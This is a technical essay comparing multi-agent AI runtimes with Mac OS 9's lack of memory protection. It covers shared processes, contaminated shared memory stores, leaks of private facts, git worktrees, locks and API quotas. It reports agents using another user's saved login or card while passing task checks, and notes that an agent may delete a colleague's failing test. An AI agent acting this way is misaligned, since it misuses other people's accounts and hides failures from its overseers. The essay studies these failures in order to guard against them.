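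Threads can also break code that used to work. LangChain automatically runs synchronous tools in a separate thread. *LangGraph .ainvoke() breaks ASGI async context* reports that tools using Django, a Python web framework, lost their database context and had connection errors as a result, because Django had tied that context to the original thread. Rewriting the tools as asynchronous functions solved the problem.

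Moving agents' code to threads also removes a useful guarantee. On a single event loop, code between two awaits runs to the end before any other agent's code starts, just as a Mac application could finish changing shared data before it called WaitNextEvent. Suppose two agents each read a shared budget of 900 euros, subtract 400 and write back the result. On one event loop, with no await in between, the budget ends at 100. In two threads, both agents may read 900 before either has written, and the budget ends at 500 although they have spent 800. (An await placed between the reading and the writing causes the same error without any threads.)

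And a thread gives an agent no memory of its own. Whatever the agents could change before, they can still change.

### Why stray writes are rare

In the earlier Mac example, a statistics program calculated a wrong address and overwrote part of a word processor's data. Most agent code can't do this because it is written in Python or JavaScript, memory-safe languages in which a program refers to objects by name and never handles their addresses. If a Python program tries to store a value at entry 80,000 of a list with 1,000 entries, the interpreter raises an error at that line and writes nothing.

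The interpreter also prevents stale references. It keeps an object for as long as any part of the program can reach it, and updates its records if it moves the object. An agent therefore can't write through an old address into memory that another agent now uses.

The exception is native code, which is compiled from a language such as C for speed or to reuse an older library. Python programs load a lot of it through libraries such as NumPy. A stray write in native code can land on any agent's data, and the hardware won't stop it as long as the address belongs to the process. The agents' data is then no better protected than applications' data was on Mac OS 9. Any Mac OS 9 application could make this mistake, but here only a limited number of libraries can, and many of them have millions of users to find their faults.

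### What agents in one process can still change

Memory safety stops accidental access to other agents' data, but it doesn't prevent an agent's code from changing data it can reach legitimately, and there is a lot of that data.

When an AutoGen agent publishes a message to several others, the single-threaded runtime passes each of them the same object, not a copy. Suppose a travel planner publishes a trip with a budget of 900 euros. The flight agent books a seat for 400 and subtracts that from the budget in the message, only to keep track of its own calculation. If the hotel agent reads the message afterwards, it finds 500. It would have found 900 if the flight agent had paused before subtracting, so the result can depend on how quickly a model replies. The distributed runtime must convert messages into data it can send to another process, so the receiving worker gets its own copy. The same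 agents could therefore behave differently there, even though Microsoft designed the two runtimes to be interchangeable.

Agents can also be shared objects. AutoGen's AssistantAgent keeps its conversation history between calls, and a programmer can give one agent to another as a tool. If the calling agent makes two calls in parallel, both use the same history. In its migration guide, Microsoft tells AutoGen users to disable parallel tool calls when they use an agent as a tool. This restriction isn't necessary in Agent Framework, because its agents keep no history unless the program passes them a session.

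**Global variables.** A global variable is often the easiest place to keep a list of open sessions, and it works well until there is a second agent. GlueClaw is an add-on for OpenClaw, and its *Multi-agent* describes such a failure. All agents shared one session map, a component labelled every agent "main", and one agent's transcripts leaked into another's. There was no memory error, and the program ran as written, but the code was written for one agent. The developers fixed it by giving each agent separate storage and its own record of sessions.

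To fix the Google sign-in error, LangChain tells programmers to create the model client once, as a global object, so that runs no longer sign in on the event loop. This is reasonable because a client usually contains nothing that agents need to change, but it removes a delay by making agents share another object.

Programs often read passwords, service addresses and similar settings from environment variables. As Ke explains, a child process gets its own copy of these variables and can change it without affecting its parent. Agents in one process share a single set. If a tool stores one customer's access key in a variable, the next agent to read that variable may send its requests on that customer's account.

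All the agents in a process share one current directory, the folder where a program looks for a file when it has only the file's name. If the hotel agent's tool changes the current directory to the hotel agent's folder while the flight agent is waiting for a model, the next file that the flight agent saves by name alone will go there. OpenClaw reduces this risk by giving each agent a default folder, but warns that the folder is "not a hard sandbox". An agent that uses a full path can still reach other parts of the disk unless the user has turned on sandboxing.

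Python code can replace almost any library function while the program is running. Hassette, an automation framework that isn't meant for AI agents, replaces Python's functions for sleeping, opening files and listing folders with versions that warn the programmer when code calls them on the event loop. This is very close to how Mac extensions patched system routines, and it carries the same risk that a faulty patch could affect code whose author has never heard of it.

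Mac OS 9 gave each application its own table of system routines, so a shared Python process is less isolated in this respect. All agents in a Python process use the same sleep function. If one agent's tool patches it, the patch applies to all of them until something removes it or the process ends.

A program that keeps its agents' files separate may still share settings among them. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* release notes (2026) warn that setting up a local model for one agent can change which tools are available to other agents on the same Gateway.

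### Errors, crashes and running out of memory

An ordinary error in one agent need not affect the others. Python and JavaScript report errors as exceptions, which the surrounding code can catch, and AutoGen's single-threaded runtime catches those that agents raise while handling messages. If the message came directly from another agent, the runtime passes the exception back to the sender. If the message was published, the runtime logs the error and by default continues. If a developer has turned this default off, the error makes the runtime discard all waiting messages and stop for every agent at its next step.

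Neither choice is ideal. With the default, if one of ten agents fails, the other nine keep working, but they may be waiting for a contribution that will never come, and the only record of the failure is a line in a log. The stricter setting makes the failure obvious but stops all the agents. Mac OS 9 did not give users this choice, so having it is still an improvement.

Exception handling doesn't help if the process itself ends. When native code tries to access memory that the process isn't allowed to use, the operating system normally ends the whole process, including every agent in it. Add-ons can have the same effect without any native code. Much like Mac extensions, OpenClaw's own type of plugin runs inside the Gateway's process, with no sandbox and as much trust as the core program. OpenClaw warns that a plugin bug can crash or destabilise the Gateway.

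Memory exhaustion is a separate danger. Suppose a server allows a process 4 GB, and ten agents in it use 200 MB each, or 2 GB in total. If one agent loads a collection of documents that takes up another 2.5 GB, the process needs 4.5 GB and the operating system ends it. The other nine agents lose their unsaved work. The operating system cannot end only the agent that loaded the documents, because it counts memory by process.

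Mac OS 9 handled memory exhaustion better than a shared Python or Node.js process does. Its fixed partitions were wasteful, but they kept one application's requests from using up the memory of the others. A shared Python or Node.js process has one pool of memory and no limits for individual agents, so one agent can use up the memory the others need. In *AI Agents Need Operating Systems, Not Just Better Models*, Pathak lists unlimited memory growth and tool calls that never end among the main production failures that agent frameworks leave unaddressed. Pathak's examples are composites rather than records of particular incidents, so they are weak evidence of how often such failures happen.

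Recovery is much easier than it was on Mac OS 9. Restarting a process takes seconds and doesn't affect the rest of the computer, and another program can do it automatically. LiveKit's supervisor regularly sends each agent process a signal that the process must answer from its event loop, and kills any process that stays blocked for too long. LiveKit notices the lost connection within about 15 seconds and sends a new agent into the call. But LiveKit runs each call in its own process, so killing a process affects only one call. If ten agents shared a process, the supervisor would have to kill all ten to stop one.

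### How the Mac failures compare

The verdicts below are for agents written in Python or JavaScript that share a process and an event loop.

| Failure on Mac OS 9 | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A program that doesn't yield stops all the others | Same | The event loop can't interrupt a task, though the freeze doesn't spread beyond the process |
| A wrong address corrupts another program's data | Weaker | Only native code can make this mistake |
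| A stale or empty reference corrupts memory | Absent, except in native code | The interpreter keeps every object that the program can still reach |
| A patch to a system routine affects every program | Same for extensions, worse for applications | Agents have no separate tables of library functions |
| One program's changes to shared variables mislead another | Same | Global variables, environment variables and the current directory belong to the whole process |
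| One crash brings down everything | Weaker | The runtime can catch exceptions, but a native crash or memory exhaustion ends every agent in the process |
| Only a restart of the computer clears the damage | Weaker | Restarting the process is enough for anything held in its memory |

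## Shared contexts and shared memory stores

Restarting a process clears its memory, but agents also save text outside the process, in transcripts and memory banks that later runs read. Some products deliberately share this text among many people. Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* describes an agent for Slack, the workplace chat service, that keeps one memory for all of a workspace's public channels, so it can use a decision from one channel to answer a question in another. Private channels have their own stores.

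People can also share a conversation without meaning to. According to OpenClaw's *Session management*, all direct messages to an agent go into one conversation by default, which suits an assistant with one owner. OpenClaw warns that if several people can message the agent, "Alice's private messages would be visible to Bob" unless the owner changes a setting.

### How one user's note changes another user's answer

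*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how one user's ordinary request can spoil another user's answer. In its example, three people ask the same hospital agent to count last year's patients. Suppose today is 15 March 2026, and the hospital admitted nobody in 2025 and two patients in February 2026.

| User | Question | What the user means | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
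| A | Count patients last year | 2025 | 0, correct |
| B | Count patients last year (past 12 months) | 15 March 2025 to today | 2, correct |
| C | Count patients last year | 2025 | 2, wrong |

A and C ask the same question and mean the same thing. C gets a different answer because of what happened to B's clarification in between:

1. Write. After answering B, the runtime saves a record of the exchange in the shared store. The record contains B's question and the database code that answered it.
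2. Retrieval. When C asks, the runtime searches the store for records that resemble the new question, and B's is a close match.
3. Insertion. The runtime copies B's record into the context for C's question, as an example of how to answer questions like this.
4. Changed answer. The model follows the example and counts the past 12 months. C sees only the number 2.

B's clarification was reasonable, and the agent handled it correctly. But the store kept B's definition of "last year" without recording that it applied only to B's question.

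In a shared conversation, the runtime puts the whole transcript into the context without searching it, so B's remark is present for every later question. Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate policy for separating tasks within a context in the runtimes they studied. When the runtime summarises a long conversation to save space, it might drop the remark by chance, but it could equally keep B's definition and lose the fact that it came from B.

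Yang and colleagues describe the process with three functions. W is the write function, R is the read function, and f is the agent:

new store = W(old store, latest exchange)

view = R(store, user, request)

answer = f(user, request, view)

The latest exchange includes who asked, what they asked, what the agent answered and any actions it took. The view is the part of the store the agent can see for the new request, such as four retrieved records or a full transcript.

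To test for contamination, the experimenter runs C's request twice, once with the store from before B's exchange and once with the store from after it. B's exchange has contaminated C's result if the added record made the answer worse for C. In the example, *f* returns 0 with the first store and 2 with the second. A changed answer is not enough to show contamination, because useful sharing changes answers too. If B's record had shown the agent which database table lists admissions, C might have got a correct answer instead of an error message.

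### The contamination experiment

Yang and colleagues tested two systems, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first, EHRAgent, writes database code to answer questions about patient records, and saves each question with its background knowledge and code for reuse. They ran it on two public hospital datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU. The second, MURMUR, simulates a Slack workspace where an agent posts messages and writes summaries for several people, with everyone's history in one context.

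They wrote 34 conventions that were harmless where they started, 11 for MIMIC-III, 14 for eICU and 9 for Slack. The conventions were of three types:

- Some changed the meaning of a term. One user asks the agent to count microbiology cultures as lab tests for a clinical dashboard. A later user who asks for the five most frequent lab tests gets a different list from the correct one.
- Some changed how the agent processed or presented results. One user wants hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero". A later user asks how many visits a patient made, and gets "nonzero" when the answer is 1.
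- Some changed the procedure. One user agrees that the agent should skip messages containing links when it counts activity, because they are usually automated. A later user asks for a ranking by total messages and gets one that leaves those messages out.

Yang and colleagues paired each convention with up to three later tasks and ran each pair three times, for a total of at most 306 runs. They used only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the convention in the store. Adding the convention contaminated 59.6% of runs on MIMIC-III, 70.7% on eICU and 57.4% on Slack.

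On eICU, 98% of the failures were wrong answers and only 2% were cases where the agent returned nothing. On MIMIC-III the split was 59% to 41%. Multiplied by the contamination rates, these figures mean that about 69% of all eICU runs and 35% of all MIMIC-III runs ended in a wrong answer that looked like any other answer. MIMIC-III has a more complicated set of tables, so code that followed the wrong convention was more likely to break altogether, which was better for the user because it showed that something had failed.

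Yang and colleagues call the problem prevalent, but their experiment can't show that. They wrote conventions that would cause a checkable error, then chose later tasks on related subjects. The EHRAgent store held only five records and the runtime retrieved four for each question, so the agent was almost certain to see the new one. On Slack, another call to GPT-4o judged whether the agent had followed the convention, so some of the contaminated runs may have done little harm, such as adding a line to a summary to suggest what to do next.

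The rates are better read as the chance that a conflicting record changes the answer once it is in the context. How often answers change in practice also depends on how often the agent retrieves such a record. If a hospital's agent retrieved a conflicting record for one question in 50, a rate of 60% would make 1.2% of its answers wrong, or six a day if it answered 500 questions. The real retrieval figure could be much lower or higher, and would probably rise as more people with different habits used the same store.

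### Cleaning the text before storage

Yang and colleagues also tested a defence that changes only the write step. Before the runtime saved an exchange, another call to GPT-4o rewrote it, with instructions to keep the core task and remove local definitions, formatting rules and working habits. If it could not separate the two safely, the runtime saved nothing. This table gives the percentage of runs contaminated before and after they added the cleaning step:

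| What the convention changed | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning of a term | 59 → 28 | 89 → 63 | 83 → 0 |
| Processing of results | 69 → 47 | 67 → 7 | 20 → 7 |
| Procedure | 44 → 41 | 64 → 50 | 67 → 7 |
| All conventions | 60 → 41 | 71 → 33 | 57 → 6 |

Some of these cells cover only three conventions, or at most 27 runs, so small differences between them mean little. The difference between Slack and the hospital data is too large for small samples to explain. The Slack store held only conversation, so once the cleaner had deleted a convention, the agent had nothing left to follow. In EHRAgent the convention was also in the stored code, which the cleaner did not change.

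In the "last year" example, the cleaner would delete "(past 12 months)" from B's question, but the code would still count from 15 March 2025. This could make the record more misleading, because it would pair a plain question about last year with code for the past 12 months, without the only words that could have alerted the model to the mismatch.

One case from the experiment involved a user who asked how much a patient's breathing rate had changed, and wanted only the size of the change. The agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. The cleaner removed the user's request for the size alone but kept the code. A later user asked the ordinary question, for which the correct answer was −1, and got 26. (Highest minus lowest isn't the size of the change between the first and last readings either, so this case combines a local convention with a plain bug. The store passed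 on both.)

How hard a convention is to remove from code depends on how much of the code it affects. A rounding rule may be a single function call, and a definition may be one condition in a query, so a program could in principle find and delete either. A procedure, such as counting each patient only once, can shape the whole query. The agent's dependence on stored code also matters. MIMIC-III questions needed an average of 2.7 tables each, and Yang and colleagues think the agent copied old code more often for these questions because writing new code was harder. They suggest storing a cleaned description of the task and writing fresh code each time. That would remove the hidden conventions, but the agent would have to redo much of the work that the store was supposed to save.

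### Tests with newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models might be better at ignoring a record that doesn't apply. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on a related problem. In the simulation, an agent does errands in people's shopping, email and payment accounts, and its shared store holds 763 past logins belonging to 99 users. The agent should use only the login of the person it is working for.

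When the runtime retrieved five notes per task, the agents saw another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks needed, but they seldom used these logins. DeepSeek's model did so in 0 to 3 of 60 runs, depending on how the notes were worded, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30.

In a harder test, So and colleagues replaced the user's own login for one app with another person's and presented it as the user's record without naming the owner. Each of the seven models used the other person's login in at least 28 of 35 runs. When the user's own login was also in the context, two of the models almost stopped making this mistake. Naming the owner in the note reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs.

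In 29 runs, an agent passed the task's official check while using somebody else's account. In one of these runs, it bought the earbuds the user had asked for, but with another person's saved card. A company that tested only whether its agent completed tasks would have counted that run as a success.

So newer models can usually ignore a note that is visibly about someone else, but not one that looks as if it belongs to the current user. EHRAgent's records contained a question, some knowledge and code, but no field for the owner, so they are closer to the second kind. GPT-4o's age is therefore less likely to explain the high contamination rates, although logins and conventions differ enough that only repeating the original experiment could settle it.

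Naming the source doesn't always help. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, gave agents preferences from several users, labelled each with its source, told the agents who the current user was and instructed them not to apply anyone else's preferences. Some agents still did. Retrieval made this worse when it ranked preferences only by their similarity to the task, because fewer than two of the ten retrieved preferences then belonged to the current user. (Labels and other checks on what enters a context are the subject of a later section.)

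### Leaks through a shared store

A shared store can also do harm by leaking information to someone who shouldn't have it, even when no answer changes. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) measured such leaks in 265 invented workplace scenarios, from discharging a hospital patient to assigning software work. In each, an agent had to make a decision using facts that several colleagues held.

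Each fact had two labels, one for whether the decision needed it and one for who was allowed to know it. For example, an agent that schedules a meeting needs to know that Avi is busy from 10 to 11, but not that Avi has an oncology appointment. An agent could therefore make a mistake by using a fact the task didn't need, or by passing a fact to a colleague who wasn't entitled to it.

Gupta and colleagues tried eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, with a strongly worded instruction to protect privacy. When each user had a separate agent and the agents had no memory, they exposed between 10.2% and 33.6% of restricted facts to the wrong user, depending on the model and on how the agents communicated. The researchers then compared types of memory, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a coordinator that passed messages between the agents:

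| Memory | Restricted facts exposed to the wrong user | Needed facts gathered | Messages per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.0% | 58.9% | 12.7 |
| Private to each agent | 10.1% | 54.3% | 12.3 |
| Shared by all agents | 34.8% | 66.4% | 5.7 |
| Private and shared | 36.5% | 65.5% | 6.1 |

With the shared store, the agents found more of the facts they needed and sent fewer than half as many messages, because they could look things up instead of asking. But the shared store also tripled the rate of exposure. An agent sending a fact in a message can consider who will receive it, whereas every agent can read a fact in the shared store. Giving agents a private store as well didn't help, because they still put restricted facts in the shared one.

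Some of the published figures look worse than they are. Gupta and colleagues report that 79.6% to 100% of runs failed, but a run failed if it leaked even one fact or missed one it needed. They also ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as exposed if it leaked in any of the three. Averaged across models, this raised the exposure rate for agents with a coordinator to 15.3%, from 11.8% in a typical single run. Human reviewers agreed with the labels for who may know a fact in only 80.6% of cases. These issues affect the exact percentages, but they applied equally to all four types of memory, so they are unlikely to explain why the shared store leaked three times as much. The benchmark may understate one risk, because it starts each task with an empty memory, while a real store collects facts for months.

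The facts that leaked were usually the ones that looked relevant. When a single agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol had access to everything, it used only 0.2% of the personal facts unrelated to the task. It used 35.7% of the private details attached to facts it needed, and 42.9% of the facts that seemed relevant to the decision but weren't. Yang and colleagues' conventions were also hard to ignore because each came from a question much like the one the agent was answering.

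Some leaks have a simpler cause: the system doesn't check who is asking. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory service that gave an agent any record whose identifier it supplied, as long as the agent belonged to the right customer. The paper reports that the service ignored which of the customer's agents was asking, although the request included this information, and that the developers have since fixed the fault. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which dividing a pooled store by user, or checking the owner of each retrieved record, blocked leaks of this kind. These faults most resemble the ones that memory protection prevents, because a rule about who may read what is enough to stop them.

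### A misleading note and a stray write

B's note about "last year" resembles the stray write on Mac OS 9, in which a statistics program overwrote part of a word processor's data. Both are accidents that do their damage later, to someone who had nothing to do with the cause. The Mac user blamed the word processor, and C, if C notices anything, will probably blame the model or the database but will find no fault in either. Both accidents are also hard to reproduce, the note because its effect depends on which other records are in the store when C asks.

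However, a stray write lands wherever a faulty calculation sends it, which may be unused memory. Retrieval selects records that resemble the question, so a note about "last year" reaches the people who ask about last year. Overwritten memory also often causes a crash or obvious nonsense, while C gets a plausible number.

**Address checks.** Memory protection would have stopped the stray write because the statistics program wasn't allowed to write to that location. A similar check wouldn't have stopped the note, because B's agent was allowed to write to the shared store and C's agent was allowed to read it. What the note says is right for B but wrong for C, and checking against a list of permitted addresses can't detect that.

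*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a closer equivalent of memory protection for agents, though the system has not yet been built. It would label each piece of memory with its owner and origin, and check the labels whenever text entered a context or led to an action. This could prevent a stranger's invoice from triggering a payment. But the checks depend on the text's origin, not its content, and the designers don't promise that stored memory will be correct. If B and C work in the same department and may share notes, B's definition could pass every check.

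**Restarts.** Restarting a Mac cleared damage from memory, but it did not repair a corrupted letter that the user had already saved. A misleading note in an agent's memory store can survive a restart as soon as it is written, because memory stores are meant to outlast the programs that write to them. Claude Tag discards an agent's working environment when a conversation goes quiet, but keeps the channel's memory. OpenClaw saves its transcripts in a database and resumes interrupted conversations after a restart.

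The definition in B's note can also spread to other records. In Yang and colleagues' model, the runtime writes to the store after every exchange, so it also saves C's wrong answer and the code based on B's definition. Deleting B's note would then leave a copy of the definition attached to a question that never mentioned 12 months. Yang and colleagues didn't measure this, because they reset EHRAgent's memory between trials. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that bad information can spread through a shared store faster than checks on individual agents can contain it, because each agent trusts the store.

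Agents' users can check stored memory more easily than Mac users could. A Mac user had no practical way to find a changed number among millions of memory locations, but an agent's notes are text that people can read. Anyone in a Slack channel can ask Claude Tag what it remembers about the channel, and correct or remove an entry. Someone has to suspect the memory first, though, and a plausible wrong answer gives them little reason to.

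Nobody wanted the statistics program to write into the letter, so Apple could have blocked all such writes without taking anything useful from the user. Blocking all sharing between agents, however, would make them less useful. *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) gave five simulated users seven different agents and let the agents learn from earlier tasks. Memory that only one user and one agent could read raised the task completion rate by about 4 percentage points, while a system that decided separately for each lesson who could read it raised the rate by up to 16 points.

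Putting everything in one shared store also raised task success, by 11.5 points, but the agents followed only 11% of users' stated preferences, no more than they did without memory. With the system that sorted lessons by reader, they followed about 90%. Between 0.9% and 4.8% of the researchers' checks still found one user's preference in another user's memory.

Sharing also helps less when a user's own history already covers the task. In a web-browsing test of their ShareMem system, Hu and colleagues found that other people's experience added 4.1 points to an agent's success rate when its user had no history with the website. The gain fell to 1.3 points when the user's history covered the websites in about half of the tasks, and disappeared when it covered those in almost all of them. Giving each user a separate store would therefore lower success rates most for new users and unfamiliar tasks,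 and very little for people who do the same work every week.

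## Shared files, locks and quotas, and stopping an agent

Agents that never read each other's notes can still damage each other's work if they share files. This happens most often with coding agents, because developers like to run several of them on one project at once.

### Two agents in one checkout

A checkout is a folder that holds a working copy of a project's files, usually managed by the version control system Git. Suppose two agents share a checkout of an online shop's code. Agent A is adding a student discount, and agent B is fixing how the shop rounds sales tax. Both changes belong in prices.py.

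| Time | Agent A | Agent B | prices.py on the disk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00 | Reads the file | | Original |
| 10:01 | | Reads the file | Original |
| 10:04 | Saves the file with the discount | | Discount only |
| 10:05 | Runs the tests, which pass | | Discount only |
| 10:06 | | Saves the file with the new rounding | Rounding only |
| 10:07 | Reports that the discount works | Runs the tests, which pass | Rounding only |

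The test behind A's report did pass. But B's copy of the file dated from 10:01, so B erased the discount when it saved that copy. Programmers call this a lost update. Both agents stayed within their permissions, and no error appeared.

If A has also saved a test for the discount in another file, B's test run fails because of a feature B has no information about, and B may delete the test or write its own discount. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, warns that two sessions in one checkout can "validate against a moving target".

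A tool that replaced only the changed lines, instead of the whole file, would have saved the discount here. It wouldn't have helped if both agents had changed the same lines.

Many developers avoid collisions by dividing up the work. In a study of people who run coding agents in parallel, *ParallelPilot* (2026) reports that 11 of 14 split tasks so that agents would not touch each other's files. Two kept their agents on separate projects, and another accepted the overlap and resolved conflicts later. Dividing the work takes no setup, but it relies on each agent staying within its part.

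### Separate working copies

A Git worktree is an additional checkout of the same project, with its own folder, branch (a separate line of changes) and index (the list of changes for the next commit). All worktrees share one store of the project's history. If A and B each had a worktree, each would edit its own copy of prices.py, so B could not overwrite the discount by saving its file.

A full copy of the repository for each agent would give the same separation. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that uses worktrees instead, because copying a large repository takes too much disk space and time.

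Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested whether the separation makes a difference. A manager agent divided the work among several others, which either had a worktree each or shared one folder with instructions to keep to their own files. PaperBench asks agents to reproduce the code behind a research paper, and Commit0-Lite asks them to write Python libraries that pass a set of tests. The scores with Claude Sonnet 4.5 were:

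| Arrangement | PaperBench | Commit0-Lite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 57.2 | 53.1 |
| Several agents in a shared folder | 55.5 | 56.1 |
| Several agents in separate worktrees | 63.3 | 59.1 |

On PaperBench, several agents in a shared folder did worse than one agent working alone. Geng and Neubig attribute this to the manager having to work out the file structure from the paper, whereas Commit0-Lite supplies the structure, so the manager can easily give each agent different files. The three-point gap between the shared folder and the worktrees on Commit0-Lite could be luck, since two runs of the worktree system on the same library scored 8.7% and 34.3%. The 7.8-point gap on PaperBench is more convincing.

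The paper's abstract reports larger gains over a single agent, of 25.6 and 14.7 points. Both are for MiniMax 2.5, which scored only 10.5 on PaperBench alone. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gains were about 6 points on each benchmark.

Worktrees separate files but little else. Geng and Neubig's agents each had a worktree but still ran on one event loop in one process. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that agents in separate worktrees still share network ports, databases and outside services unless someone separates those too. If A starts a test server on port 8000 and B then tries to start one on the same port, B's server fails to start, and B's tests may check A's version of the shop.

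Worktrees can also share permissions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, if a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command in one worktree, the approval usually applies in every worktree of that repository. A user who does this for the discount agent has therefore usually approved the command for the rounding agent too.

Claude Code enforces part of the boundary. While a session is in a worktree, Claude Code blocks edits to the main checkout and any shell command it can't verify will stay outside the main checkout. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a less strict coding assistant, which creates a worktree for every task but works directly in the user's folder if the project isn't in Git or has no commits yet. This lets the assistant start in any project, but a user who runs two tasks in such a folder has no protection from lost updates.

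**Copy-on-write.** Some file systems, including Apple's APFS and Btrfs on Linux, can give each agent what looks like a full copy of a folder without duplicating the data. They store unchanged data once and copy a block only when an agent changes it. Suppose 200 agents work on a project that takes up 5 GB, including its compiled files. Full copies would need 1,000 GB, but if each agent changes 50 MB, copy-on-write needs about 15 GB.

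Copy-on-write could help where worktrees don't. A new worktree normally contains only the files that Git tracks, so each agent has to compile the project again. Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes this problem in *Towards self-driving codebases*. Several hundred agents compiling on one machine read and wrote many gigabytes per second, which slowed the whole system. Lin asks whether copy-on-write could bring an easy improvement but doesn't report trying it.

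### What waits until the merge

A and B still have to combine their two versions of prices.py. Git compares both with the last version they had in common. If the agents changed different parts of the file, Git combines the changes automatically. If they changed the same lines, Git reports a conflict and someone has to choose. This is better than the shared folder, where the discount was lost without anyone knowing.

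Agents' changes can conflict even when each agent is given different files. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined a sample of conflicts between agents' branches and found that in 47.3% of them, the two agents had written changes to entirely different files. This can happen because the changes Git compares are not always the ones an agent wrote for its task. If an agent's branch started from somebody else's unfinished branch, for example, the merge includes that person's changes too. The sample was stratified, so the percentage doesn't show how common such conflicts are in general. The paper recommends running the actual merge as a test in every case when that takes few resources, instead of predicting conflicts from lists of files.

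Changes can also clash without touching the same text. Suppose A renames the function price_with_tax to final_price throughout the project while B adds a new page that calls price_with_tax. Git merges the two without reporting a conflict, and the new page crashes. Each agent's tests passed because the names matched within its worktree, so only a test run after the merge can catch the error.

*Claim Plane* (2026) proposes to catch such clashes earlier. Before an agent writes anything, it must declare what it plans to change and what it assumes will stay the same, and a program checks this against the other agents' declarations. In the example, the program could have delayed either the renaming or the new page. But this works only for clashes that can be detected from the declarations, and an agent often finds out what it needs to change only after it has started.

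Merging also takes time. Geng and Neubig's manager merged one agent's work at a time, and an agent whose work caused a conflict had to fetch the latest version, fix the conflict and submit again. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Commit0-Lite, four agents and a manager took 26 minutes on average, compared with 12 for a single agent, and cost more than four times as much. Results improved when the number of agents rose from two to four but got worse with eight, partly because agents working on closely related files spent more effort on conflicts.

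### Locks that agents hold

A lock is a record that lets only one program use something at a time. Before Cursor gave its agents separate copies of the project, it tried to coordinate them with a lock. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes agents of equal rank that shared one file listing who was doing what. An agent was supposed to lock the file, write down the task it was claiming, and release the lock.

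Agents held the lock too long or never released it. Some failed while holding it, some tried to take a lock they already had, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. Lin's later article puts the figure at one to three and says more prompting didn't help.

Neither article includes the measurements behind the figure, but a calculation shows what it implies. Suppose an agent working alone needs 12 minutes for a task and holds the lock for 5 of them. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so all the agents together can finish at most one task every 5 minutes, or 12 an hour. One agent alone finishes 5 an hour. The limit is therefore

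12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 times the throughput of one agent

whether there are 3 agents or 20. To get a figure of two or three, agents must have held the lock for between a third and a half of their working time. A conventional program would need it for a few thousandths of a second. But an agent may take the lock and then make several model calls to decide which task to choose, so the figure is plausible. It applies to this use of a lock and says little about twenty agents in general.

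Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency control, in which agents can read the file freely but a write is rejected if the file has changed since the agent last read it. The same check would have stopped B from overwriting the discount. Lin found this approach simpler and more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead.

Cursor eventually succeeded by taking coordination away from the agents that wrote the code. Planner agents created tasks, and each worker completed one in its own copy of the project, with no information about the other workers. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, but Cursor gave up some correctness to reach this speed. When every commit had to be free of errors, a single typo had been enough to halt the whole system, so Cursor allowed a small, steady number of errors and suggested having an agent clean up before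 each release.

Locks work better when ordinary code takes and releases them, because a model might fail to do either. In *KISS Sorcar*, the assistant's code locks a repository while it merges a finished task, so that two merges can't interleave. It calls a model during that sequence only if a conflict requires it.

Even a well-written program can crash while it holds a lock, and the usual remedy is a lock that expires. Suppose agent A claims a task at 10:00 for five minutes, and the runtime renews the claim every minute while A's process is alive. The process dies just after the renewal at 10:02. The claim runs out at 10:07, and agent B can then take the task.

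An expiring lock creates a new problem if A's computer was only asleep. If it wakes at 10:08, A carries on as though it still had the claim and saves its result over B's. The store can prevent this by numbering claims. A's claim was number 41 and B's is 42, so the store refuses anything marked 41 from then on.

OpenClaw has the same problem with conversations, because it allows only one run per conversation and a dead run would block the next one. OpenClaw's *Command queue* explains that diagnostics release a blocked conversation only if no work is active in it. If a run is still active but has stopped making progress, the diagnostics log this and leave the conversation blocked. This avoids the risk of two runs in one conversation, but the user may have to wait for a time limit to end the stalled run.

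### Quotas for calls, memory and processor time

Agents can also exhaust a resource they share without touching the same file. Suppose a model provider allows a company 600 calls a minute, and ten agents share the account. If one gets stuck retrying a failed request and makes 550 calls a minute, the other nine have only 50 left between them.

A limit of 60 calls per agent would protect the other nine agents from the faulty one. It would also hold a busy agent to 60 when all the others were idle, wasting calls as Mac OS 9's fixed memory partitions wasted memory. A compromise is to reserve 40 calls for each agent and let any agent use the remaining 200. The faulty agent could then use at most 240, and each of the others would still have its 40.

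OpenClaw limits the number of runs instead. By default, four main runs and eight subagent runs (runs by agents started by other agents) can be active at once. This makes the company less likely to exceed its quota, but it doesn't stop one run from using far more than its share.

Even when agents run in separate sandboxes, whatever they still share needs quotas. OpenAI reported that in 2026 its separately sandboxed agents left each other messages on a shared package server, and that heavy agent traffic made the server unavailable.

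Linux control groups track the memory and processor time that a group of processes uses and apply limits to the group as a whole. When the group reaches a soft memory limit, the kernel slows its processes down and tries to reclaim memory, and at a hard limit it kills processes. An administrator can also freeze or kill a whole group.

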